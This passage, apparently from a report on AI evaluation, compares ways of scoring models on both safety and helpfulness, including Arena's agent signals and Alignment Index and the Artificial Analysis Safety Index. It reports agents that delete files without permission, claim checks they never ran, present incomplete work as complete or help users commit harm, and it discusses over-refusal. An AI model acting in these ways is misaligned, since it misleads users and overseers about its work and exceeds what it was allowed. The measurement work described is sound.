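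Either way, the rule changes at most 6.1% of the votes with complete ratings, because clinicians voted against their own ratings only 4.0% of the time on harmlessness and 2.1% on accuracy. In the earlier example, two models had harmlessness failure rates of 18.0% and 7.2%, and the less safe one won 52% of votes. If the analyst reversed every vote for a harmful answer over a harmless one, that model's win rate would fall only to about 51%, and it would still rank first.

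The adjusted score also mixes preference and safety, with no stated weight. Elhassan and colleagues warn that it isn't a definitive safety ranking, and elsewhere they recommend reporting failure rates directly, which works better. For example, a 10% limit on harmlessness failures would leave four models in their data, in this order of preference: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat, MedGemma 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. A hospital could set a different limit for each specialty, provided all the models had answered the same cases.

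### Arena's measures for agents

An agent may spend an hour writing and running code, so a vote between two replies captures little of what it did. When Arena launched its Agent Arena leaderboard in June 2026, it therefore replaced pairwise votes with five signals from each session:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
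- whether the agent fixed mistakes that the user pointed out
- how quickly it recovered from errors in its commands
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist

Arena assigns a model to each session at random, so no model systematically gets harder tasks or more demanding users. The main weakness of the clinicians' comparison was that it lacked this safeguard. On each of five signals, Arena compares a model's average outcome with the average across all models, then averages the five differences. In one week, it recorded 160,480 tasks.

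None of the five original signals measures harm. A user who wanted help with a fraud and got it would mark the task as a success and might praise the agent. Users can also approve work they haven't checked. Arena found that agents occasionally present incomplete work as complete, and a user who doesn't notice will count that as a success. Arena revised the signals in November 2026 and introduced an Agent Arena Index.

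Arena measures some of these failures separately. On October 8, 2026, Arena published its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. But even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run.

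The index averages about 3,300 sessions per model. If a fault occurs in 1% of a model's sessions, that is enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, but it would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. Arena's examples are of agents failing their own users, whereas the December leaderboard covers agents that faithfully help a user do harm.

Arena in effect publishes separate rankings, since it lists the Alignment Index as its own leaderboard next to those for text and agents. It also uses the cost of each session to identify Pareto optimal agents, meaning those that no other agent beats on performance or cost without being worse on the other. It could do the same with performance and alignment.

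### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

*Toward a safer future* (2026), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, introduces a safety index that also includes some helpfulness. The index combines five sets of tests and doesn't use pairwise votes. It averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests on similar subjects that it answers, with extra weight on refusals. If the index counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would come first.

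Very different models can get the same score. Suppose refusals have two-thirds of the weight in an ordinary average.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 99% | 70% | 89.3% |
| Permissive | 90% | 88% | 89.3% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |

The permissive model helps with ten times as many harmful requests as the strict one. A bank and a school might choose differently between them, but neither could make that choice from the index alone. Artificial Analysis helps by also charting refusal rates separately against its measure of general ability.

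The index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Artificial Analysis left out bias and manipulation because the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. Sycophancy is also on its list for later versions. The narrow scope makes the scores less contentious, but a model can score well and still flatter a user into a bad decision.

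Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without a separate safety filter, to simulate what a motivated attacker could do. A company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filter would need a different test.

### The case for one number

If a weighted sum describes the choice, a person who chooses A over B has put more than 64% of the weight on helpfulness. Publishing separate columns for safety and helpfulness leaves the weighting to readers, many of whom will look only at the first. Companies that route requests automatically also need a rule that picks one model. An operator that states its weight can defend it, and critics can show what would happen with a different weight.

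The general factor that Petrova and Burden found also gives some support for summarizing safety itself in a single score.

The objection to a single index is that no weight suits every use, and that users shouldn't be able to trade away other people's safety. An operator can meet much of this objection by first excluding models that fail a threshold for severe harm and harm to others, then ranking the rest with a weighted index. Beside the index, the operator would publish the failure rates, the threshold, the weight used and the weights at which the order changes. For A and B, if both pass, the operator would report that B ranks first unless helpfulness gets more than 64% of the weight.
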